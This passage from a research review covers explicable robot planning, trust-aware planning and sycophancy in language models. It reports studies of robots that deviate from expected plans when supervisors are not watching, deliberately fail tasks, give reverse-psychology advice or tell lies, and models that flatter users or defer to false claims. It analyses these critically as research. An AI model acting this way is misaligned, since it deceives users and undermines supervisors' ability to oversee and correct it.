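The three new methods did significantly better than the MCEs on both measures (p < 0.001), and people reported a lower workload on the TLX (p = 0.0068). The new methods didn't differ significantly from one another.

Breaking up an explanation doesn't help by itself, since the group given the MCE in random pieces did worse than the group given it whole. A random piece may arrive long before the action it explains, or after it. The plan-prefix group received more corrections than the MCE groups and still did better, which suggests that good timing can make up for a slightly longer explanation.

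The comparison with the any-prefix method is less fair. An MCE is by definition the shortest explanation that makes the plan optimal, yet the any-prefix method needed only three corrections where the "MCE" had five. The MCE in the study apparently had to make a planner produce the robot's exact plan, which is a stricter condition than making that plan optimal.

The planted mistakes are a strength of this design, because participants who accepted whatever the rover did would have missed them. Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of marked actions as greater trust, but together with the higher accuracy it looks more like better understanding. A weakness is that they excluded people for failing to catch the planted mistakes, so they chose their sample partly by performance on the task they were measuring. The remaining groups were about the same size, 18 to 20 people, so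 there is no obvious sign that the exclusions favoured one method.

### Surprises in a kitchen

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* examines when people want an explanation and what it should contain. The researchers surveyed 33 students, doctoral researchers and academics, who saw a picture of a kitchen robot and read short descriptions of it doing something unexpected. In the paper's main example, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The user expects it to go to the table first, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

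Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the analysis used the scale as it appeared in the survey, the fitted model gives a 0.42 probability of wanting an explanation for someone who isn't surprised at all and 0.89 for someone in the middle of the scale.

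They also rated how useful six possible explanations would be, again from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contains | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| The robot's current beliefs at length | 3.88 |
| The robot's current intentions at length | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

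For the dishwasher, the key circumstances might be that it is closed and that the robot can't open it with its hands full. In model reconciliation, the first is a fact about the starting state and the second is a precondition. So the explanations people rated highest contain the kind of information that model reconciliation provides. The ones they rated lowest mention only the goal or the action, which the user in this example would already know.

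The survey measures what people think they would find useful, not whether they understood the robot better. Every participant also saw short and long explanations of the same action side by side, which probably made the extra detail more noticeable than it would be in a real kitchen. However, participants relied on their own expectations. The researchers chose actions likely to surprise people, but they didn't have to give anyone a false map or leave out a rule.

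### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Participants | Source of the mistaken belief | Robot | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, second experiment | 27 people | Outdated map from the researchers | Mock control screen | Judgement of plans, requests, opinions |
| *Order Matters*, second task | 87 online workers | Map without the dangers | None | Route found, workload |
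| Zakershahrak and colleagues | 94 online workers | Rules left out of the introduction | Simulation | Mistakes caught, workload |
| *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* | 33 students and academics | People's own expectations | One picture | Surprise, wish for an explanation, ratings |

None of these studies used a physical robot or had a robot decide whether to explain or to conform. In three of the four, the researchers gave participants the mistaken belief and therefore knew exactly what to correct. Participants had held it for only a few minutes and had little reason to defend it. A commander who has worked in a building for years might be slower to accept that a corridor no longer exists.

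In all the studies, people wanted explanations more often when the robot did something unexpected, but some wanted them even when it behaved as expected. Commanders asked for explanations of about a third of the explicable plans, and the kitchen survey suggests that about two in five people would want an explanation of an action that didn't surprise them. Both samples are small, and the game rewarded caution, but a robot that behaves as expected should probably still be ready to answer questions.

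The experiments gave mixed results on how long explanations should be. Students who explained plans marked every difference unless they had to be brief, and commanders apparently coped with complete explanations of either length. In the kitchen survey, people gave lower ratings to explanations with unnecessary detail. The rover's supervisors did better with six corrections at the right moments than with five at once. One possible reason is that the commanders' corrections stayed in view on a map, while the rover's supervisors had to remember theirs while solving puzzles. If so, the number of corrections, which both the MCE and MEGA are meant to keep low, is a poor measure of effort whenever people have to remember an explanation.

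The two lines of work on order and timing also make conflicting assumptions. Progressive explanation assumes that people rethink the whole plan after every correction, while the next-action method assumes that they don't reconsider earlier actions. The next-action method did about as well as the method that keeps all earlier actions consistent. The tasks may explain the conflict, because people in the maze had to produce a complete route while the rover's supervisors judged one action at a time. No experiment has compared the two assumptions on the same task.

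## A supervised robot over many tasks: trust and the freedom to deviate

Most commanders in the search-and-rescue study said their trust in the robot had grown, but each worked with it for only one session. Someone who supervises the same robot for months may stop checking what it does. The robot then has less reason to take a less efficient route just because it looks normal. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) work out when a robot should build trust by doing what its supervisor expects and when it should use that trust to follow its own best plan.

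In this setting, a supervisor is responsible for the robot's work. Before each task, the supervisor decides whether to watch the robot or do something else. If they watch and see something unexpected, they may stop the robot. Trust here means accepting a risk, either by leaving the robot unwatched or by letting it carry on when its plan looks wrong.

### A planner for each task and a planner for trust

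At the lower level, the robot prepares up to three plans for each task:

- The perfectly explicable plan is optimal in the mental model, if necessary after an explanation.
- The balanced plan costs less but still looks somewhat odd.
- The robot's own optimal plan comes without an explanation.

The upper level chooses among these plans using a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. The states are levels of trust, and the actions are the three kinds of plan. Each trust level has its own fixed task, so the robot can prepare all its plans in advance. The robot knows the current trust level, for example by asking, and the probability ω(i) that the supervisor will watch at level i. This probability falls as trust rises.

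A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top. With any other plan π, trust changes as follows:

| What the supervisor does | New trust level | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't watch | i + 1 | 1 − ω(i) |
| Watches and keeps their trust | i | ω(i) · P(EX(π)) |
| Watches and loses trust | i − 1 | ω(i) · (1 − P(EX(π))) |

EX(π) is the plan's explicability score, and P turns it into a probability. A supervisor who wasn't watching learns only that the robot finished the job, so an odd plan builds as much trust as an expected one in that case.

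The expected cost of a plan at trust level i is

(1 − ω(i)) · C_e(π) + ω(i) · C_w(π),

where C_e is the cost of the plan and any explanation, and C_w is the cost if the supervisor watches. If the supervisor stops the robot, C_w consists of the actions taken so far and a penalty for not finishing. The robot minimises the total over all future tasks, with later ones counting for less.

### One task, then another

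Suppose the robot's best plan costs 5, the explicable plan costs 8, and being stopped costs 20 in total. The supervisor always stops the best plan if they see it.

| Chance of being watched | Expected cost of the best plan | Cost of the explicable plan | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · 20 = 17 | 8 | Conform |
| 0.1 | 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 20 = 6.5 | 8 | Deviate |

The best plan costs 5 + 15ω on average, so for a single task the robot should deviate if ω is below 0.2.

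Future tasks make the robot more cautious. Suppose the chance of being watched is now 0.18 and there is one more task with the same costs. The supervisor won't watch the second task if trust rises, but will watch it with probability 0.8 if trust falls, and the robot will then have to conform.

- Conforming now costs 8, and the next task costs 5, which makes 13.
- Deviating now costs 7.7 on average. The next task costs 5 with probability 0.82 and 8 with probability 0.18, or 5.54 on average, which makes 13.24.

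The robot should therefore conform, although deviating would have a lower cost for the first task alone. More generally, if losing trust adds D to later costs, the robot should deviate only if 5 + 15ω + Dω < 8, or ω < 3/(15 + D). Here D is 3, so the limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues first tried the method on a version of the Mars rover problem in which a Martian observer underestimates how much the rover can carry. The rover conformed at the lowest three of four trust levels and followed its best plan at the highest. Its expected total cost, starting from the lowest level, was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always conformed.

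### Ten rounds as a supervisor

They then recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants earned 100 points when the robot reached its goal. They could earn another 100 by labelling images instead of watching, but lost 200 if the robot failed. They earned 50 for stopping a robot that seemed to be doing something wrong. After each round, participants filled in a four-question trust scale, and their answers determined the robot's next task.

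The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best plan looked wrong to them. The trust-aware robot followed the plan they expected at the two lower trust levels and deviated from it at the two higher ones. The researchers compared this robot with three other strategies, excluding anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. The group sizes in the third column are inferred from the paper's test statistics.

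| Strategy | People recruited | People analysed | Trust after the last round, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | Higher, shown only in a graph |
| Explicable or optimal at random | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.39 |

People trusted the trust-aware robot significantly more than the random one (p = 0.032) or the one that always followed its best plan (p = 0.0008). The growth in trust did not differ significantly between the trust-aware and always explicable robots (p = 0.149), but with 28 people the test could easily have missed a difference.

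The exclusions make these results harder to interpret. Supervisors who trust a robot are expected to watch it less, so the exclusions probably removed some of the people who trusted it most.

The difference in cost looks enormous. Adding the robot's plan costs to the minutes people spent watching gives an average of 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always conformed. Nearly all of this comes from a single task:

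| Task | Cost of the explicable plan | Cost of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest trust) | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 (highest trust) | 500 | 19 |

Conforming for ten rounds would cost 170 on the third task and 5,000 on the fourth. The experiment shows that a robot can avoid a high-cost detour without losing people's trust, but how much it saves depends on a cost the researchers chose. Deviation was also easier to accept in the fourth task, because the robot's best plan looked merely longer than necessary on the supervisor's map, whereas in the other three tasks it looked impossible.

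The data support the assumption that people watch less as their trust grows. The researchers used the three comparison groups to estimate the chance of watching at each trust level, which fell from 0.72 at the lowest to 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 at the highest. All four estimates are above 0.2, so the robot in the example with costs of 5, 8 and 20 would never deviate with these supervisors.

### Has the robot earned this trust?

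Before letting a robot deviate from the expected route, the supervisor needs to know that the robot's map is right where it differs from the supervisor's. Taking the expected route shows only that the robot can follow that route. A robot with a faulty sensor could build trust by taking the expected route and then fail the first time it took its own. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the robot's map was always correct.

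Zahedi, Verma and colleagues assume a correct robot model throughout, and say this is why complete trust is acceptable. They acknowledge that the assumption may be false, and suggest including a small chance that the robot fails while nobody is watching, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. In the example, suppose an unwatched deviation has a 2 per cent chance of failure and a failure costs an extra 100. With ω = 0.1, this adds 0.9 · 0.02 · 100 = 1.8 to the expected cost of the best plan, bringing it to 8.3, so the robot conforms.

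They expect such penalties to keep the robot from building complete trust where it isn't warranted. But under their transition rule, trust still rises every time the robot conforms, and it falls only when the supervisor sees a plan that looks wrong. The penalties may therefore stop the robot from deviating and still leave it with a supervisor who never watches.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier, similar system, in which a robot clears a table while a person decides whether to intervene. When the robot was reliable, it moved plastic bottles first and left the wine glass until people trusted it more. In an online test with 201 people, participants intervened on the glass 31 per cent less often than with a robot that moved the glass first. Success with bottles is limited evidence about glasses, but it is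 at least evidence of the robot's ability.

In a simulation, Chen and colleagues then gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of failing with the glass. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take over the glass. This gave a better average result than maximising trust (−1.36 compared with −1.65). The arm could not speak, but a robot that could would do better to say that it often drops glasses, since failing on purpose misleads people about how well it handles bottles.

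### When nobody is looking

A robot that behaves as expected only while supervised resembles an employee who slacks off when the manager leaves. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) describes this risk and points out that a robot needs no selfish motive to behave this way, because it may also be serving other people or belong to a company that rents it out.

The equations of trust-aware planning would produce the same behaviour in a helpful robot and an exploitative one. Whether deviation serves the supervisor depends on what the designer puts into the robot's model. Deviation serves them if the robot pursues their goal, counts the costs they care about, and departs from the expected plan only because the supervisor has a false belief. Avoiding rubble that the supervisor doesn't know about meets these conditions.

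In Sengupta and colleagues' delivery example, a robot can save a trip by carrying coffee and a parcel on the same tray. One supervisor worries about spills, as people may have in the earlier example of drinks and electronics on a tray. A robot that waited until this supervisor looked away to combine the deliveries would be acting against their wishes.

One test is whether the supervisor would accept the plan if they knew what the robot knows. The robot could find out by explaining. But it doesn't explain its optimal plan, and the model carries no information from one task to the next, so the supervisor's map stays wrong. Telling the supervisor about the rubble once could make the detour look normal from then on.

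The supervisor can also remove the robot's incentive to deviate by checking at random. In the one-task example, watching slightly more than a fifth of the time is enough. Sengupta and colleagues calculated a rate of about one third for a simplified version of their delivery task and asked 32 students to choose how much of an hour to spend watching. In the first of five rounds, 18 watched more than necessary and nine watched too little. Their choices moved closer to the calculated rate in later rounds. The method works only if the supervisor keeps checking after the robot has behaved well for a long time, which is when people in the trust-aware experiment watched least.

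### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is calibrated if it matches what the robot can really do. According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), calibrating trust is often more desirable than maximising it. Three of the four people behind trust-aware planning gave this idea a formal definition in later work with Erin Chiou. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, call trust appropriate if

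P(success, as the human believes) = P(success | M^R).

A supervisor trusts a robot too much if they expect it to succeed 95 per cent of the time when its true success rate is 70 per cent. But the definition takes the true rate from the robot's own model, so a robot with a wrong map would aim for the wrong level of trust.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt the transition rule in trust-aware planning, under which a supervisor who sees an odd plan either keeps the same level of trust or loses some. In its experiment, 123 participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of a robot. In one video, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl. Instead of taking the block within easy reach, it unstacked others to get at one underneath. People's trust still rose, apparently because the robot had succeeded. The rule may be more accurate when the supervisor stops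 the robot before it can finish.

People may also trust a robot for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants followed an attentive robot's wrong recommendations even though it had performed badly and hindered them. A planner that tries to influence trust may exploit such tendencies. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear. When the robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it said, it sometimes deliberately recommended the opposite of what it was trying to get the person to do. Rewarding the robot for gaining trust corrected this, but such a reward doesn't depend on whether the trust is deserved.

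A robot can build trust by asking for help, without hiding its limits. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), a robot that collects objects can try by itself or ask its supervisor to help. It estimates the supervisor's trust from their behaviour, so the supervisor doesn't have to report it. According to the model's estimates, asking for help with difficult objects could raise trust. The team also performed better with the trust-aware strategy than with one that ignored trust.

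## When the expectation is mistaken: following wrong requests and sycophancy in language models

In trust-aware planning, the supervisor's map can stay wrong as long as the robot works around its errors. This may do little harm while the supervisor only watches, but if they also use the map to decide what to ask for, the robot can follow their instructions exactly and still do something they didn't want.

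### A reward written for the wrong world

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study this problem for robots that maximise a reward. They assume that a person has an outcome in mind and writes a reward function that would produce it in their own model of the task. If that model is wrong, the reward function may not produce the intended outcome in the robot's actual environment.

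They write D^H for the person's model of the task without the reward, and D^R for the robot's. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. "Stay out of the lab" becomes x(lab) = 0 and "reach the office" becomes x(office) > 0, where x(s) counts visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. Three definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose meets all their expectations in D^H.
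- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in D^R breaks an expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in D^R, whether or not it maximises the reward.

In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward the supervisor would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch, so searching for the "true" reward can't help. The example depends on rewarding the press itself. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both models.

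An office example shows how a robot can work out what a person meant. A colleague wants a parcel delivered and doesn't want the robot to enter a lab where an experiment is running. They think the lab is locked, so they don't mention the lab. The reward is 10 for the delivery and −1 for each move.

| Route | Moves | Return in D^H | Return in D^R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Lobby | 6 | 4 | 4 |
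| Through the lab | 2 | Impossible | 8 |

The lab is actually unlocked, so a robot that maximises the reward goes through it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method instead asks what the colleague must have expected when they chose this reward:

1. It lists the states that every optimal policy in D^H visits. These are possible goals, here the corridor and the office.
2. It lists the states that no optimal policy in D^H visits. These may be forbidden, here the lobby and the lab.
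3. It looks for a policy in D^R that visits everything on the list of possible goals and nothing on the list of possibly forbidden states. The corridor route qualifies, so the robot takes it without asking anything.
4. If boxes block the corridor, no policy qualifies. The robot asks about the conditions it would have to break, such as "Do I need to visit the corridor?" and "Do I need to avoid the lobby?" The colleague says no to both, and the robot uses the lobby.

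Until it has to ask, this robot behaves much like an explicable planner, since it treats everything the colleague expected as something they might want. The method uses linear programming for each step. (The published program requires only that visits to a possible goal be zero or more, which is always true, so it needs a small positive minimum instead.)

In tests on five kinds of grid task, the new method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and always took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the reward a designer intended, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. However, only the new method could ask questions, and the simulation always answered them correctly. The method also needs D^H in advance, so the robot must already know what the person is wrong about.

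### Things the person thought were bound to happen

People also leave things they want out of their requests if they expect to get them anyway. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk past certain landmarks. A metro route would meet the request but miss the landmarks.

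Their method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal must pass through. A bottleneck in the tourist's model may be a subgoal the tourist never stated, and the robot's route may skip it. The robot doesn't need to know the tourist's exact model, because it collects the bottlenecks from every model the tourist might have. It then works out which ones it can visit on a single trip and plans its questions so that it expects to ask as few as possible.

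Suppose the candidate subgoals are crossing a bridge, which is closed, and visiting the main square, which the robot can include in its plan. The robot should ask about the bridge first. If the tourist wants to cross it, no plan will satisfy them. If not, the robot can include the square without asking. If the robot asked about the square first, it still wouldn't know whether the tourist wants to cross the bridge. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always best to start with the subgoals the robot can't achieve.

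On 8-by-8 grids, this reduced the average from 11.6 questions to 3.2 in three of the four environments. The fourth had few bottlenecks and needed about 3.2 questions either way. Planning the questions took more than five minutes on these grids. A program again supplied the answers, but Tulli and colleagues plan studies with people. The answers show what the tourist wants, but the tourist still doesn't know that there is a metro.

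### A planner that can correct a belief can also plant one

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) consider robots that deliberately give people false beliefs. They point out that a robot can do this without malice or a badly specified goal. The search used in model reconciliation can also find lies if the robot drops the rule that corrections must be true. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily.

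This wider search still includes the true corrections, so its shortest answer is never longer than the shortest true explanation and may be shorter. But it has more options to check. If the two models differ in three of 20 possible statements, there are 8 sets of true corrections, but more than a million sets of changes if false ones are allowed. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier.

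An earlier version of the paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), gives the survey results in detail. The researchers asked 147 online workers to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. The participant's teammate was a person in one group and a robot in another. A third group judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate.

| Behaviour | Response |
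|---|---|
| Falsely saying that an area has been searched, to steer the teammate elsewhere | Divided in all three groups |
| Falsely saying that a door is blocked, because this explains a route in one message | More favourable, with about 60% positive when the teammate was a robot |
| Giving a true explanation that played no part in choosing the route | Mostly favourable, with only 15% opposed when the teammate was human |
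| Blocking the teammate's path so that they have to open a locked door | Mixed when the teammate was human, about 60% positive when it was a robot |

When participants learned that the teammate would discover the lie about the door, only the group with a robot teammate still viewed the lie positively.

*When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019) reports that Kambhampati concluded people were open to deception for the greater good, especially when the teammate was a robot. In that group, however, the robot was the one being deceived. When a robot deceived a person, opinions were as divided as when one person deceived another. The questions also stated that the lie would help the team, but a real robot would have to predict whether it would. A rescuer who falsely believes a door is blocked may later avoid it when it is the quickest way to a victim.

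### What researchers mean by sycophancy

A language model can also leave a false belief in place by agreeing with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, but they use the word for other behaviour too. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts them by what the model responds to and how openly it does so. The table gives the number of papers on each type, and a paper can count towards more than one.

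| | User's factual claims | User's opinions | User's abilities or character | User's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as agreement or praise | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit, such as framing or omission | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The most studied type of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer to agree with a user who is wrong. Implicit factual sycophancy includes continuing a conversation without correcting a false premise.

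Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Ninety-four per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. On a scale from −3 to 3, open praise and emotional validation averaged 1.15, while deference through tone or softened feedback averaged 0.14. Benchmark results also conflict, with Google's Gemini ranking as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another.

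### Sycophancy compared with explicable planning

Explicable planning and sycophancy both bring a system's behaviour closer to what a person believes or expects. The comparison below is only structural. It doesn't come from the research on sycophancy or show that the two have a common cause.

| | Explicable planning | Factual sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| What the system matches | The plan a person expects from the robot | The answer a person believes or seems to want |
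| What stays true | The plan must work in the robot's model | The answer may contradict what the model would otherwise say |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly the robot, through a less efficient plan | The user, or someone affected by what the user does next |
| Does the false belief survive? | Usually, unless the robot explains or the person learns by watching | Yes, and it may grow stronger |

The most important difference is in the second row. If a colleague expects the office robot to use the corridor, the robot can make that plan work by clearing the boxes. But a language model can't make Nice the capital of France by agreeing with a user who thinks it is.

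A robot that conforms to people's expectations uses extra time or energy, which gives its designer a reason to limit how far it conforms. A language model uses almost no extra time or computation when it agrees with a user, so its designer lacks that reason.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on personal questions. One set was 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these writers they weren't at fault in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed the user's actions in 47 per cent of responses to statements about potentially harmful behaviour.

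Two experiments with 1,604 people then compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice. In one, participants read a response to an imaginary conflict. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own life with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's ratings were on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imaginary conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
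|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic responses 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments. They were also more willing to use the sycophantic model again and trusted it more, though it hadn't earned that trust.

The experiments measured intentions and compared two kinds of advice without a group that received none. Some of the difference may therefore come from the non-sycophantic advice moving people away from their position. In the second experiment, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel justified. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates of agreement may not apply to current models.

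A false belief can also grow stronger when everything the system presents is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with a game in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guess the rule behind them. The rule is that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that they go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example is valid but also fits the mistaken guess.

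Suppose a player considers the two rules equally likely, and one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the player assumes the examples are random, each one that goes up by two multiplies the odds of the narrower rule over the true one by ten. After two such examples, the player is 99 per cent sure of the wrong rule. The player's reasoning is sound, but the assumption is false because the chatbot chose the examples to fit the player's guess.

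In Batista and Griffiths's experiment with 557 people, 5.9 per cent of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences. The default chatbot increased people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

### Requests based on false beliefs

Wrong requests are common in programming. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with coding agents and judged 47 per cent of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and changed what they did in only 19.1 per cent of those cases.

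In the paper's main example, a program fails because it can't find a software package. The user thinks the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but not fix the error. A better agent would check the environment and run the program in the right one.

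The BASIS benchmark has 390 cases of this kind, covering software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues tested six models with two prompts, one that asked only for a solution and another that asked the model to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution. The second prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score from 24.4 to 37.5, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 26.0. But Claude Sonnet 5's score for preferences fell from 31.9 to 27.5 with the second prompt.

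Scores rose much further when the models saw ten turns of earlier conversation, reaching an average of 68.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so many of the failures without that history may reflect missing information. Language models wrote and graded the cases, and the main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was one of the models tested. Human experts agreed with its solution scores 83 per cent of the time in a sample of 300.

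BASIS doesn't show why a model follows a mistaken request. The model may be deferring to the user, or it may never have detected the mistake.

### Approval, uncertainty or too much weight on a claim

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate agreeable answers higher, and models learn from those ratings. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent of the experts agreed that this kind of training is the main cause.

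Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that models also give way because they are unsure. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of answers that chose option a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. A simulated user then suggested a new, incorrect option.

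| Questions | Switched when H = 0 | Switched when H > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0, where the model otherwise always gives the same answer, "pure sycophancy". But such a model may still treat the user's suggestion as new evidence, so this switching also needs an explanation.

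Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models generally revise their answers in response to claims in a conversation, and that factual sycophancy occurs when they give an unsupported claim too much weight. They gave four frontier models questions with a false claim attached and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works more often than they followed the user. When a user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the one from the more reliable source.

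The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that models agree only to please whoever is reading. Approval could still be the original cause, because a habit learned from users' ratings could persist when no user will see the answer. The user's role still matters, since the models followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party.

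Their results show why sycophancy can be hard to reduce. The next table gives how often two of the models adopted a suggested answer. Half of the suggestions were correct.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 resisted users more but also often ignored sources it should have followed. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made models accept suggestions less often from both users and reliable sources. A test that measures only resistance to users would give a high score to a model that rejects suggestions from everyone.

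### Does the rule for robots carry over?

The robot examples suggest that a system may conform to a person's mistaken expectation or correct it, but should never leave the person with a false belief that will harm them. This rule is stricter than explicable planning, which lets a robot conform without checking what the false belief may lead to.

The rule works well for requests like the one about the missing package. The agent can use the right environment and tell the user why reinstalling wouldn't help. If it fixed the problem silently, the user would probably make the same request next time. Correcting a false belief may not be worth an interruption if the belief won't affect anything the user does, but the agent has to predict that it won't, as the robot does when it lies about the door.

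A language model has much less room to conform to a user's expectations on factual questions. It can adapt its tone, level of detail and vocabulary, but it can't treat a false answer as merely a less efficient plan. A limit on lost return, like the one in safe explicable planning, would help only if the return accounted for the harm of a wrong answer. Users' ratings may not account for that harm, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

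The rule also assumes that the system knows better than the user. The user may be right, as in two-way dialogue with a robot, and a model that corrects every disagreement would repeat Opus 5's mistake with reliable sources. In a personal conflict, the model has usually heard only one side, but it can point out what it doesn't know and ask how the other person sees the situation. The sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' study was significantly less likely to mention the other person.

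To check whether a system follows the rule, researchers would have to measure what the user believes afterwards. Batista and Griffiths did this by asking players for their final guess and how confident they were in it. BASIS scores only the model's response, so an agent could score well on it even if a real user still thought the package was missing.
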